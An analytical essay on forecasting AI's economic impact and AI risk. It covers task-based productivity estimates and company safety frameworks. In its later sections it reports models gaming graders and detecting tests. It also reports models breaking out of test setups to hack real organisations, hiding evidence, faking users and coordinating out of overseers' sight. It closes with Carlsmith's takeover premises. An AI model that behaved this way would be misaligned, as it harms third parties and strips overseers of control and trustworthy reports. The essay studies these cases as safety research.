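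Some evidence also suggests that AI is less useful in real research than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with internal OpenAI and Google data on time horizons, the length of tasks their AI completes with 80% success. Horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Those in the original *AI 2027* scenario were more than 100 times as long as either. Internal and benchmark horizons need not match, because workplace tasks are messier than METR's. But according to Naam, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, and a constant difference in task difficulty would not explain that.

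## Task-by-task estimates of AI's economic impact against aggregate growth

The gap between AI's benchmark results and the work it completes on the job also matters for forecasts of the whole economy. Economists have mostly made these forecasts by listing the tasks people do for pay, rating how far AI could speed up or take over each one, weighting the ratings by wages or employment, and adding up the results. The rival approach treats the economy as a single loop in which AI does more of the work, the extra output pays for more AI, and growth speeds up. The best-known task-based estimate is a gain of less than 1% over ten years, while models of the loop allow faster growth than any country has ever had.

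### From occupations to tasks

Carl Frey and Michael Osborne made the most famous early estimate in *The Future of Employment* (2013). They and a group of machine-learning researchers judged whether computers could do each of 70 occupations. An algorithm then extended these judgments to 702 occupations, using nine measures of how much a job requires abilities such as originality, persuasion and manual dexterity. They concluded that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Thirteen years later, American unemployment is 4%. Frey and Osborne estimated what would be technically possible, not how many jobs would disappear, so this doesn't refute them, but it shows that exposure to automation is a poor guide to employment.

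The 47% estimate also depended on treating each occupation as a single unit. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used the tasks that individual workers reported doing and estimated 9% for the United States. Most people in occupations classed as high-risk spend part of their time on tasks that machines do badly.

Tyna Eloundou and colleagues applied the task method to language models in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023). Human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a language model, or software built on one, would at least halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality. By this standard, about 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed to AI, and about 19% had at least half. Eloundou and colleagues did not forecast whether or when employers would use AI for these tasks. Estimating the economic gain also requires the share of exposed tasks that are worth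 automating and the saving on each.

### Acemoglu's estimate

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, supplied both. He relied on a version of Hulten's theorem, which holds that a small saving in one part of the economy raises overall productivity in proportion to the size of that part:

productivity gain = share of GDP in affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks

Productivity here means total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* lists the main inputs. About 20% of American job tasks are exposed to AI, employers could profitably automate about 23% of those within ten years, and the average saving is about 27%. That saving applies only to labor, which makes up a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so the total cost saving is about 14.4%. The result is

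share of GDP affected = 0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046

productivity gain = 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

or 0.66% over ten years. The abstract of an earlier draft, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), put the gain at no more than 0.71%. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. Allowing for harder tasks lowers his estimate to about 0.5%.

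The 27% is the input most clearly based on the abilities of early models. It averages the results of two experiments, one with professionals using the original ChatGPT for writing tasks and one with customer-support workers using an assistant built on GPT-3. The formula applies that saving to a period that runs into the 2030s. The other two inputs are also dated. Eloundou and colleagues rated exposure to the language models of 2023, and the 23% comes from a study of computer vision, which Acemoglu used as a stand-in for AI in general.

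Updating the 27% alone would not change the conclusion much, since the gain would be only 2.5% over ten years even if AI eliminated the entire labor cost of the affected tasks. Raising either of the other inputs alone to 100% gives about 3%. But the inputs multiply, so doubling all three raises the gain eightfold, to 5.3%. More capable AI would probably raise all three together, since it could do more tasks, would be worth using for more of them and would save more on each. Capability is therefore a strong candidate for the driving variable, but the formula does not include it.

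*Contra Acemoglu on AI* criticizes Acemoglu's paper for claiming to cover AI's whole economic impact while leaving out the most important ways AI could affect the economy. New products and faster scientific research are obvious candidates. Acemoglu doubted that such effects would be large within ten years. He may be right, but ratings of existing tasks provide no evidence for this. Relying on those ratings also means assuming that people will keep dividing up work as they do now, even after AI changes which arrangements make sense. Lucas criticized this kind of assumption.

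### An economy that pays for its own automation

*GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, makes capability depend on investment. Spending on chips, data centers and research increases effective compute, which lets AI do a larger share of tasks and use fewer resources on each. Output rises, and part of the increase goes back into AI.

Comparing Acemoglu's model with GATE is an imperfect test of detail against simplicity, because each has some of both. Acemoglu's formula is short but relies on ratings of thousands of tasks, while GATE adds many adjustable settings to a simple loop, including limits on energy and on how fast companies can build new capacity.

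A simplified relation, which leaves out machinery and land, shows what such models predict:

output = [f × aᵖ + (1 − f) × hᵖ]^(1/p), with p = 1 − 1/σ

f is the share of tasks that AI does, a is the amount of AI work on each of those tasks, and h is the amount of human work on each of the others. Output, a and h all start at 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1, tasks are complements, and doing much more of one adds little to output unless the others increase too.

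Suppose σ is 0.25, so that p is −3, and AI work becomes practically unlimited. Output then approaches h ÷ (1 − f)^(1/3). The limit depends on what happens to the people whose tasks AI has taken over. In GATE's two extreme cases, these workers either leave the labor force for good or move smoothly to the remaining tasks.

| Share of tasks AI does | Maximum output if displaced people stop working | Maximum output if they move to other tasks |
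|---|---|---|
| 4.6% (Acemoglu's share) | 1.02 times the original | 1.06 times |
| 50% | 1.26 times | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 2.2 times | 22 times |
| 99% | 4.6 times | 460 times |
| 100% | no limit | no limit |

The largest figures are not realistic, because land, energy and machinery would run short before output grew that much. But the table shows that a model of this type also predicts a small gain if AI does only 4.6% of tasks. The two sides therefore disagree more about how much automation to expect than about how it affects output. Acemoglu fixes the share of automated tasks in advance, while in GATE it grows as the economy invests.

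The table also implies that growth could stay ordinary for years and then speed up sharply as AI takes over the last few tasks. This makes the aggregate approach hard to test early, since slow growth in 2026 would fit both a small effect and a large one that has barely begun.

GATE assumes that a single well-informed planner chooses investment to maximize the long-run value of everyone's consumption, whereas real investors are uncertain and compete with one another. Its basic results are therefore better read as what would happen if the economy invested as well as it could. An optional setting adds uncertainty, which would probably slow investment. The model also ignores shortages of training data. It treats the list of tasks as fixed, so Acemoglu's critics could make part of the same complaint about GATE.

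### Anthropic's revenue

If AI is starting to pay for its own expansion, AI companies' revenue should rise long before national output does. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Forecasters had already underestimated AI companies' revenue in 2025 by almost half.

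These sales look large compared with Acemoglu's estimate. In an American economy of roughly $30 trillion, a gain of 0.66% is about $200 billion a year, and he expected it to take a decade. Anthropic's sales alone are now running at $68 billion a year. Some of its customers are outside the United States, and spending on AI doesn't directly measure the gain from using it. Still, if customers value AI at somewhat more than its price, and other companies' sales are also large, the gain could pass $200 billion a year well before the decade ends.

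Anthropic's revenue growth slowed, though, from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Extending the second-quarter rate would have given a third-quarter forecast of about $28 billion, two-thirds too high. Part of the slowdown came from price cuts and discounts, which reduced revenue by about $600 million. The company also had to buy expensive computing power on short contracts, which contributed to an operating loss of $567 million. Unlike a plain extrapolation of revenue, GATE allows for this kind of friction. Even so, growth of 47% a quarter would multiply revenue almost fivefold in a year.

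Revenue also measures what customers spend on AI, not what they gain from it. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), most of the revenue came from customers' use of tokens, the units of data that a model processes. A software company that spends an extra million dollars on tokens and sells no more software has become less productive. Some of Anthropic's growth may also have come at the expense of its rivals. The figures show that companies are willing to spend heavily on AI, as the aggregate models would predict, but evidence that this spending is paying off has to come from the customers' own output.

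### From lines of code to finished software

Software is the best place to look, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of each stage of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who started using AI tools with developers from the same calendar week a year earlier who had been about equally active.

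The tools fall into three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as the programmer types, interactive agents write and edit code alongside the programmer, and autonomous agents work on a task alone. The table shows output after adopting all three, relative to what it would have been without them.

| Stage | Output with AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
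| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at every stage. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to weak links, the steps that still need people and limit the output of the whole process. Someone has to review the code, combine it with other people's work and decide whether the product is ready. They estimate σ between AI's output and the human effort that follows it at 0.25, the value used in the table of output limits above.

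Suppose, for example, that a release depends equally on code and human review, and the amount of review is fixed. With σ at 0.25, doubling the code raises releases by 21%. Multiplying it by ten raises them by 26%, which is the most that any amount of code can achieve.

The study is usually summarized as finding a 180% increase in coding activity and a 30% increase in releases, which slightly exaggerates the gap. The 180% figure includes autonomous agents. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not estimate these agents' effect on releases, because the agents cannot release software directly. Without them, commits rose by about 140%, which is a fairer comparison with the 30% but still leaves a very large gap.

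Acemoglu's 27% saving is surprisingly close to these results for releases, though far too low for commits. If developers work the same hours as before, 1.3 times as many releases means that each takes 23% less time, while 2.8 times as many commits means that each takes 64% less. Early experiments on single tasks may have come close to the right saving for finished software in 2026, partly by accident, because AI's abilities and the losses at later stages offset each other. These results don't test his other two inputs, and software is the field in which AI is most advanced.

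Even a released app may not benefit anyone. Demirer and colleagues also tracked four large app marketplaces, where new apps have become more common since mid-2025. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share of apps failed to find even a modest audience. The extra apps may be bad, or people may need more time to discover them. The data are consistent with either explanation.

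The study also leaves out software that companies build for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit. Because it compares developers across years, its estimates of AI's effect could include the effects of other changes, although the researchers checked their method on coding tools without AI. But these limitations would not easily explain the central pattern. A forecaster who knew only how much faster AI could write code would have greatly overestimated how much new software people would release, and overestimated how much they would use by far more.

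### Productivity and jobs in 2026

National statistics show no sign of a boom. Output per hour in American business rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. FXStreet's *Stronger productivity trend becoming more evident* (2026) puts average growth since the end of 2019 at 2.0% a year, so a naive forecast that extended this trend would have missed by only about 0.1 percentage points. While AI improved, growth slowed from 3.0% in 2024 to a first estimate of 2.2% in 2025, as CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs* reports.

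These figures are consistent with both Acemoglu's estimate and no effect at all, because they vary too much from quarter to quarter to reveal an effect as small as the one he estimates. A gain of 0.66% over ten years adds less than 0.07 percentage points a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) initially put annualized productivity growth at 1.4% in the second quarter, and Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives 3.6% for the next.

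The result also depends on how fast productivity would have grown without AI. Between 2007 and 2019, output per hour grew by 1.5% a year. If growth would otherwise have returned to that rate, AI could be adding as much as 0.6 percentage points a year, about nine times Acemoglu's figure. The comparison is rough, because output per hour also rises when workers get more equipment. The faster trend also began before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so AI cannot be the whole explanation.

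The jobs figures are just as hard to interpret. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, and revisions removed another 78,000 from the previous two months' figures, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Yet unemployment fell to 4.0%. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, explains that it fell because people left the labor force, which shrank by about 178,000 in November and by 1 million over the year.

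GATE's harsher scenario would shrink the labor force, because people who lose their work to AI stop looking for jobs and no longer count as unemployed. But retirement and lower immigration would also shrink it, and the details of the report do not point to AI as the cause. Leisure and hospitality lost the most jobs of the industries Rainey lists, 31,000, and language models can do little of that work. Manufacturing added 13,000 jobs, helped by investment in AI.

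If AI were abundant across the economy and human work were the bottleneck, employers should be competing for people to do the remaining tasks, and pay should be rising faster than prices. Instead, hourly wages rose 3% over the year while prices rose about 3.7%. The economy as a whole does not yet seem to have weak links like those in software, probably because AI still does too small a share of the work.

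### Whether the bottlenecks will last

So far the evidence favors the detailed approach over crude extrapolation from AI's abilities, although an even cruder forecast of unchanged productivity growth has done as well as either. But the exposure lists left out the detail that mattered, which was how tasks depend on one another. A list can rate coding, code review and product testing separately without recording that a release needs all three. Demirer and colleagues captured most of this dependence with the order of the stages and a single number for how poorly one stage substitutes for another. GATE can also include such bottlenecks, so the absence of its predicted growth from the figures does not yet show that its mechanism is wrong.

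The bottlenecks could be temporary. Demirer told Eastwood that companies are using workflows designed before AI, and suggested smaller teams, more people at the final stages, and AI tools for chores such as summarizing meetings and getting approvals. AI could also take over more of the review. In the simplified relation, automating 99% of tasks instead of 90% doubles the maximum output even if displaced workers do no other work, and multiplies it by more than 20 if they move to the remaining tasks.

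There is little sign of this in the software data, which run from 2022 to early 2026. With autocomplete alone, commits rose by 36% and releases by 10%, a little over a quarter as much. With interactive agents added, releases rose about a fifth as much as commits. Developers produced much more code with better tools, but the later stages limited releases at least as much as before. The models released since then are much more capable, and if they can review and test software as well as write it, releases should begin to catch up with commits. An elasticity of 0.25 would then be out of date, as is a cost saving measured with the first version of ChatGPT.

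## AI companies' risk tables and capability thresholds

AI companies' safety frameworks treat hazards much as the task lists behind economic forecasts treat tasks, rating each one on its own. OpenAI's list included cyberattack, which turned out to be the right hazard to watch in 2026. But some of the year's worst incidents happened while companies were testing how well their models could hack. The models pursued the goals of the tests in ways nobody intended, which is roughly what the crude claim about high scores predicts.

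### How a risk matrix misranks hazards

Institutions usually compare hazards with a risk matrix, a grid with categories of likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. Each cell has a label such as "low", "medium" or "high". Organizations use these grids for risks as different as terrorism and highway construction. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, noted that few researchers had checked whether the matrices improve decisions, and showed mathematically that they can make decisions worse.

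Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, and a matrix splits each scale at 0.5. It labels a hazard high if both values are above 0.5, medium if only one is, and low if neither is. The size of the risk is likelihood times severity.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Size of risk | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |
| B | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low |
| C | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.035 | Medium |

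Hazard B is four times as large as the others but gets the lowest label. In all three cases, likelihood and severity add up to 0.75. Cox used this relation to show how badly a risk matrix can perform. Among hazards with that sum, every one labeled low is larger than every one labeled medium, so ranking them at random would work better. The reversal happens because the more severe hazards are less likely. That pattern is normal, since small floods and thefts are more common than large ones.

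Matrices also give very different hazards the same label. If hazards are spread evenly over this grid, the labels guarantee the right order only when one hazard is labelled high and the other low, as in one pair in eight. Cox found that typical matrices can reliably compare fewer than one pair in ten.

A finer grid helps, but some problems remain. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that a matrix agrees with the true ranking of risks only if its designer follows certain rules. One rule is that if the rarest category starts at zero, no cell in it can get the top label. Such a category includes hazards so unlikely that their likelihood times severity is almost zero, however terrible they would be, so a matrix that breaks the rule will rank some tiny risks above larger ones. But following the rule means that an unlikely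 catastrophe, the kind of hazard that worries people most about AI, can never get the top label.

Risk consultants know about these problems and use matrices anyway. Talbot (2018) argues that matrices focus attention, keep workshops on track and start discussions that are sometimes more useful than the ratings. This is a reasonable argument for using matrices to structure a discussion, but it gives no reason to trust the resulting rankings.

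### From grids to capability thresholds

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2023) was close to a matrix, rating models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. The 2025 version keeps only the high and critical thresholds. OpenAI confirmed in May 2026 that this framework was still the foundation of its approach.

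A capability threshold is based on whether a system has a dangerous ability. This avoids Cox's reversal, because nobody multiplies a likelihood by a severity, but the rating contains no information about how likely people are to use the ability or how likely the model is to misuse it on its own initiative. The labels are also still coarse, since a model that barely reaches High gets the same rating as one just short of Critical.

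The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly sets critical capability levels for weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation and AI research. It also covers models that might undermine human control.

Anthropic has moved further from the risk table. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It tied those safeguards to capability thresholds for weapons and for automating AI research, but set no threshold for cyber operations, which it listed only for further investigation. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and loosened the commitment. The July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), relies on a safety roadmap and regular risk reports. Outside reviewers examine some of the reports, and the notes on the old safety levels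 are now in an appendix.

A written report can describe how hazards interact, which a row in a table cannot. But it is harder to tell whether a company has broken a promise to write a good report than a promise to stop. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research group GovAI, welcomes the added transparency but notes that the reports still depend largely on what the company says about itself. On balance, GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep.

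### From a test to a rating to a safeguard

OpenAI's rating of Astra shows how a threshold works in practice. In early August 2026, several days of internal tests indicated large advances in coding and hacking. OpenAI combined the results with expert assessments and concluded on the evening of August 6 that it could not rule out Critical ability. The next day, it announced this and paused some internal work.

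OpenAI followed the same steps for a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests that informed the Critical cyber rating from those included only for information. It then covers threat models, which describe how someone could use the model's cyber capability to do harm, and the safeguards meant to prevent that harm.

An outside test later supported the rating. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports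 that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer".

The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start, so a real attack would have been harder. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also stresses that the models ran without their cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what the public versions would do. But a capability threshold is about what a model can do without safeguards, and by that measure OpenAI's rating looks right.

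The naive baseline also did poorly on the test. A forecaster who assumed that the next model would match GPT-5.6 Sol would have predicted failure in every run.

### What the tables caught and what they dropped

Companies have often raised a rating before they had proof that a model had reached the threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons. OpenAI did the same for biological weapons two months later and for cyberattacks in February 2026, when it first treated a model as High in that category. On this evidence, the tables made companies act on suspicion, as their designers intended.

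However, the ratings came after the first real break-ins. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organizations' systems during a test, and Anthropic found out only in August. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes how models in training at OpenAI spent more than two months exploiting an internal software system. They first used it to pass messages to one another and later gained administrator control. OpenAI noticed in early July, when the system crashed. It removed the models' access, fixed the flaws and continued training. Days later the models found another way to communicate, and soon afterward they got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI raised the possibility of Critical ability about two to four weeks after the attack.

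Breaking into a few organizations does not meet the Critical threshold, which requires a model to defeat many well-defended systems, so the rating was not necessarily late by OpenAI's own standard. But tests were supposed to reveal an ability before it did harm, and here the harm came during training and testing. More than a year earlier, the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had expressed moderate worry about the 2025 version's thresholds, "especially for cyber". It welcomed the new attention to misaligned models inside the company but found the planned safeguards against them inadequate.

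The most disputed omission is persuasion, which OpenAI removed from its framework in April 2025. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) led with that change. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, rejected the company's argument that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. He also put the argument to OpenAI's own model, o3, and got the reply that it was "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing", with a recommendation to restore persuasion at least as a research category. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework five months after OpenAI removed persuasion. The two companies had access to much the same research, so the choice of rows probably depends a lot on judgment about which risks a safety framework should cover.

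During a test by AISI in 2026, a Claude model posted malicious code to a public software project and met resistance from its maintainers. Field reports that the model then hid evidence of what it had done, created a false user to support its request, and broke into a maintainer's email. OpenAI's old persuasion category would not have flagged this, because its Critical threshold required a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests, and a few fake comments fall far short of that. The comments mattered because the model combined them with hacking, and a table that rates each ability separately has no place to record the combination.

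### What training for high scores predicts

The score-seeking mechanism does not depend on any particular hazard. In 2020, researchers at DeepMind collected early, harmless examples of simple systems that scored well without doing what their designers wanted. A boat in a racing game drove in circles to collect bonuses and never finished the race. A robotic claw learned to hover in front of a ball so that the human judge thought it had grasped the ball.

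A simple inequality shows when this should happen. Let q be the chance that an honest attempt earns the reward, and let c be the chance that the grader catches a cheat. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, training favors cheating when

1 − c > q

On an easy task, where an honest attempt succeeds with probability q = 0.8 and cheating is caught with probability c = 0.5, honesty has the higher expected reward. If the task is so hard that q is 0.1, cheating has five times the expected reward of honesty. A more capable model may cheat more or less, because it solves more tasks honestly, which raises q, but may also hide its cheating better, which lowers c. With q at 0.9 and c at 0.05, cheating again has the higher expected reward, 0.95 to 0.9. The mechanism therefore predicts more cheating on harder tasks and under weaker graders, but not that more capable models always cheat more often.

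The evidence fits this fairly well. Rogero describes a benchmark on which models that didn't cheat on standard tasks started cheating on harder versions. Studies disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. One found that they do, except among OpenAI's GPT models. Another found that they do, except among Claude models, and a third found that they cheat less. An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research gives more direct support. It led the model o3 to believe that its users and its grader wanted different things, and as training went on, o3 increasingly sided with the grader.

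Recent models also seem to cheat more deliberately than the boat did. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a blog post, describes models that reason about how they will be evaluated and make multi-step plans to exploit the evaluation. Telling them not to cheat often has little effect. In a 2025 METR test, a model cheated in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 70% when asked not to reward hack, and 95% when asked to use only the methods the designer probably intended.

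Cheating on a test is far from taking over a government, so the argument for takeover depends on models carrying the habit into other situations. An Anthropic study provides some evidence that they can. Mowshowitz, in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, quotes its main result, that models which learned to cheat on real training tasks also attempted sabotage and cooperated with malicious actors. Ordinary safety training then made them behave well in conversation but not in more complex work. But the researchers had taught the models about cheating strategies beforehand, and Rogero notes that telling a model during training that cheating was acceptable greatly reduced the spread to other bad behavior. Whether cheating leads to sabotage seems to depend on details of training that the crude claim leaves out.

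### Christiano's numbers

In his November 2026 Hinton Lectures, Paul Christiano went well beyond the direction that the mechanism predicts. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as putting the chance of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. By takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. He told Dwarkesh Patel that the risk for the next year alone was closer to 10% than to 1%, and higher if developers take no precautions that slow them down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

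Most of the precision in these figures doesn't come from the score-seeking mechanism. Christiano forecasts about a one-in-three chance that AI far better than people at almost everything will exist within a year at the current pace. He then adds his judgment of how well companies and governments would respond. The mechanism explains why such a system might be dangerous, but someone who accepted it completely could still put the chance of takeover at 1% or 90%. Even Christiano's own short-run view depends on more than the mechanism, because he thinks better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models.

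### Break-ins during safety tests

The best-documented incidents of 2026 let us test both risk models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems. In each, Anthropic had asked a model to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target and had said the model had no internet access. The model did have access, because an outside partner had set up the tests incorrectly.

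Anthropic first blamed the setup, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were a simulation. It later decided that two kinds of misaligned behavior had also contributed. The models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and they were willing to risk harm to finish the task. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and then used stolen credentials to get into a security company's database.

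The researchers reran that incident from various points, changing what the model saw. Stronger hints that the systems were real made it more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed its actions, and only unmistakable evidence made it stop. Copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the task history were much more likely to recognize it as real. This suggests that working toward the goal had affected how the model interpreted what it found.

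The other cases were less alarming. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It was much less likely to continue when there were hints that nobody had authorized the attack. An internal research model stopped as soon as it concluded that the systems were real, but it continued in most reruns.

Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they were doing. This fits the score-seeking mechanism better than an AI with secret plans. At least some of the exercises may also have had no legitimate solution. Anthropic says it had never before tested a hacking exercise with no solution inside the permitted systems. In such an exercise, q is zero and the pull toward unintended means should be strongest.

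If training rewarded models for explaining away evidence, they should do it more as training goes on. Anthropic found examples in its training records, but the rate did not rise, and newer models did it less, which also counts against the mechanism. The company could not identify a single cause. Training might reward persistence and produce the biased reasoning as a side effect, but that is an explanation after the fact.

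The capability thresholds did worse on these incidents. They could establish that the models were able to hack, which the exercises were meant to test, but not what the models would do with that ability when the setup went wrong. Anthropic's other pre-release checks also gave no warning of behavior this severe. Anthropic says its partner could still have prevented all four break-ins with an ordinary institutional precaution, isolating the tests from the internet. It also says its newer live monitors reliably catch the behavior. But a separate monitor that reads models' reasoning missed the worst incident because it treated Claude Mythos 5's claims about a simulation as true.

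### Why cheating rates differ so much

If every company trains models for high scores, the crude claim seems to imply that all the models would cheat. A July 2026 article in The Decoder reports that every leading model AISI examined had tried to cheat on cybersecurity tests. But cheating rates vary widely. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. For example, one agent that had to free storage space deleted a large file that another team was using.

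| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The last figure comes from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), which also reports that the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI or Anthropic. The highest rate in the table is almost 80 times the lowest. One of the most capable models in the world cheated least, so growing capability alone cannot determine how much models cheat.

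The inequality suggests another possible predictor, which is how reliably a company catches cheating during training. Anthropic's results weakly support this. In a simulated version of its worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Adding training tasks aimed at good behavior also reduced biased reasoning. But companies publish little about their graders, so outsiders can't use this variable to predict which models will cheat.

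A less comforting explanation for the low rates is that models may be recognizing the tests. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes Christiano as saying that AI systems can become aware that they are being tested and already adjust their behavior to suit the evaluator. A model that cheats only when it detects no test would get the same score as one that has stopped cheating. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, which prevents companies from training on them but does not stop a model from noticing that it is in a test.

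The measured rates also depend on who reviews the records. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises and checked every record individually. With ordinary prompts, 37.1% of the successful results involved cheating. One earlier review of the same benchmark had found cheating in 0.3% of all records, and another had found it in 3.4% of successful ones. These reviews covered different models, and the first also included failures, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap this large. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

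A model's behavior also depends on the other agents around it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 AI agents. About 33% cheated in the first round, when they could see no work by other agents, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat succeed. Among agents who saw a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected, 34% still cheated. Rates measured on agents working alone may therefore be a poor guide to behavior in the large teams of agents that companies now use.

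### A warning without a number

Defenders of thresholds can fairly reply that a company has to decide whether to release a specific model on a given day. The Critical threshold led OpenAI to restrict work on Astra within a day of reaching its conclusion. The claim that "training for high scores teaches cheating" applies equally to the model that cheats in 0.8% of runs and the one that cheats in 62.8%, so a company can't use it to decide which one to hold back.

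Still, a company that takes the mechanism seriously will spend more on its graders, assume that a model may leave the test environment, and avoid treating good behavior in a test as proof of good behavior elsewhere. Anthropic adopted several of these measures after the break-ins. It now tests models on a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution and has renewed its efforts to remove training tasks that reward bad behavior. The mechanism was well known long before 2026, and these steps would have been useful earlier.

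Cheating could cause more total harm even if it becomes less frequent. AISI warns that the consequences could grow even at a constant rate, because more capable models could do more damage and be harder to catch. If the rate halves while the average harm per incident rises tenfold, total harm is five times as large. A risk matrix is poorly suited to multiplying rate by harm, and a capability threshold does not include that calculation.

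The obvious compromise is to add a row for cheating to the table, but the row would be unreliable. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists five conditions a risk must meet: plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Gray Swan's tracker makes it harder to argue that cheating can't be measured. Even so, with a threshold of, say, 5%, the same model would pass or fail depending on which reviewer did the counting. A company could also train its models until they passed the test, a weakness the row would share with the leverage ratio and the risk weights.

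## Risk models that multiply many steps

Unlike a risk matrix or a capability threshold, some detailed models give a catastrophe a numerical probability. The modeler splits a catastrophe into steps that must all happen, estimates how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the estimates:

P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

The equation is always true. Errors come from the numbers people put into it, or from a catastrophe that arrives by a different route.

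### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, applied this method to the risk that AI systems will take power from people. The simple mechanism behind this risk is that power helps with almost any goal, so a capable system with a flawed goal has a reason to gain power and to resist anyone who tries to stop it. Carlsmith considered systems that make plans, understand what power over people would do for them, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as scientific research or political strategy. He asked what would have to happen by 2070 for such systems to cause a catastrophe.

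| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
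| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

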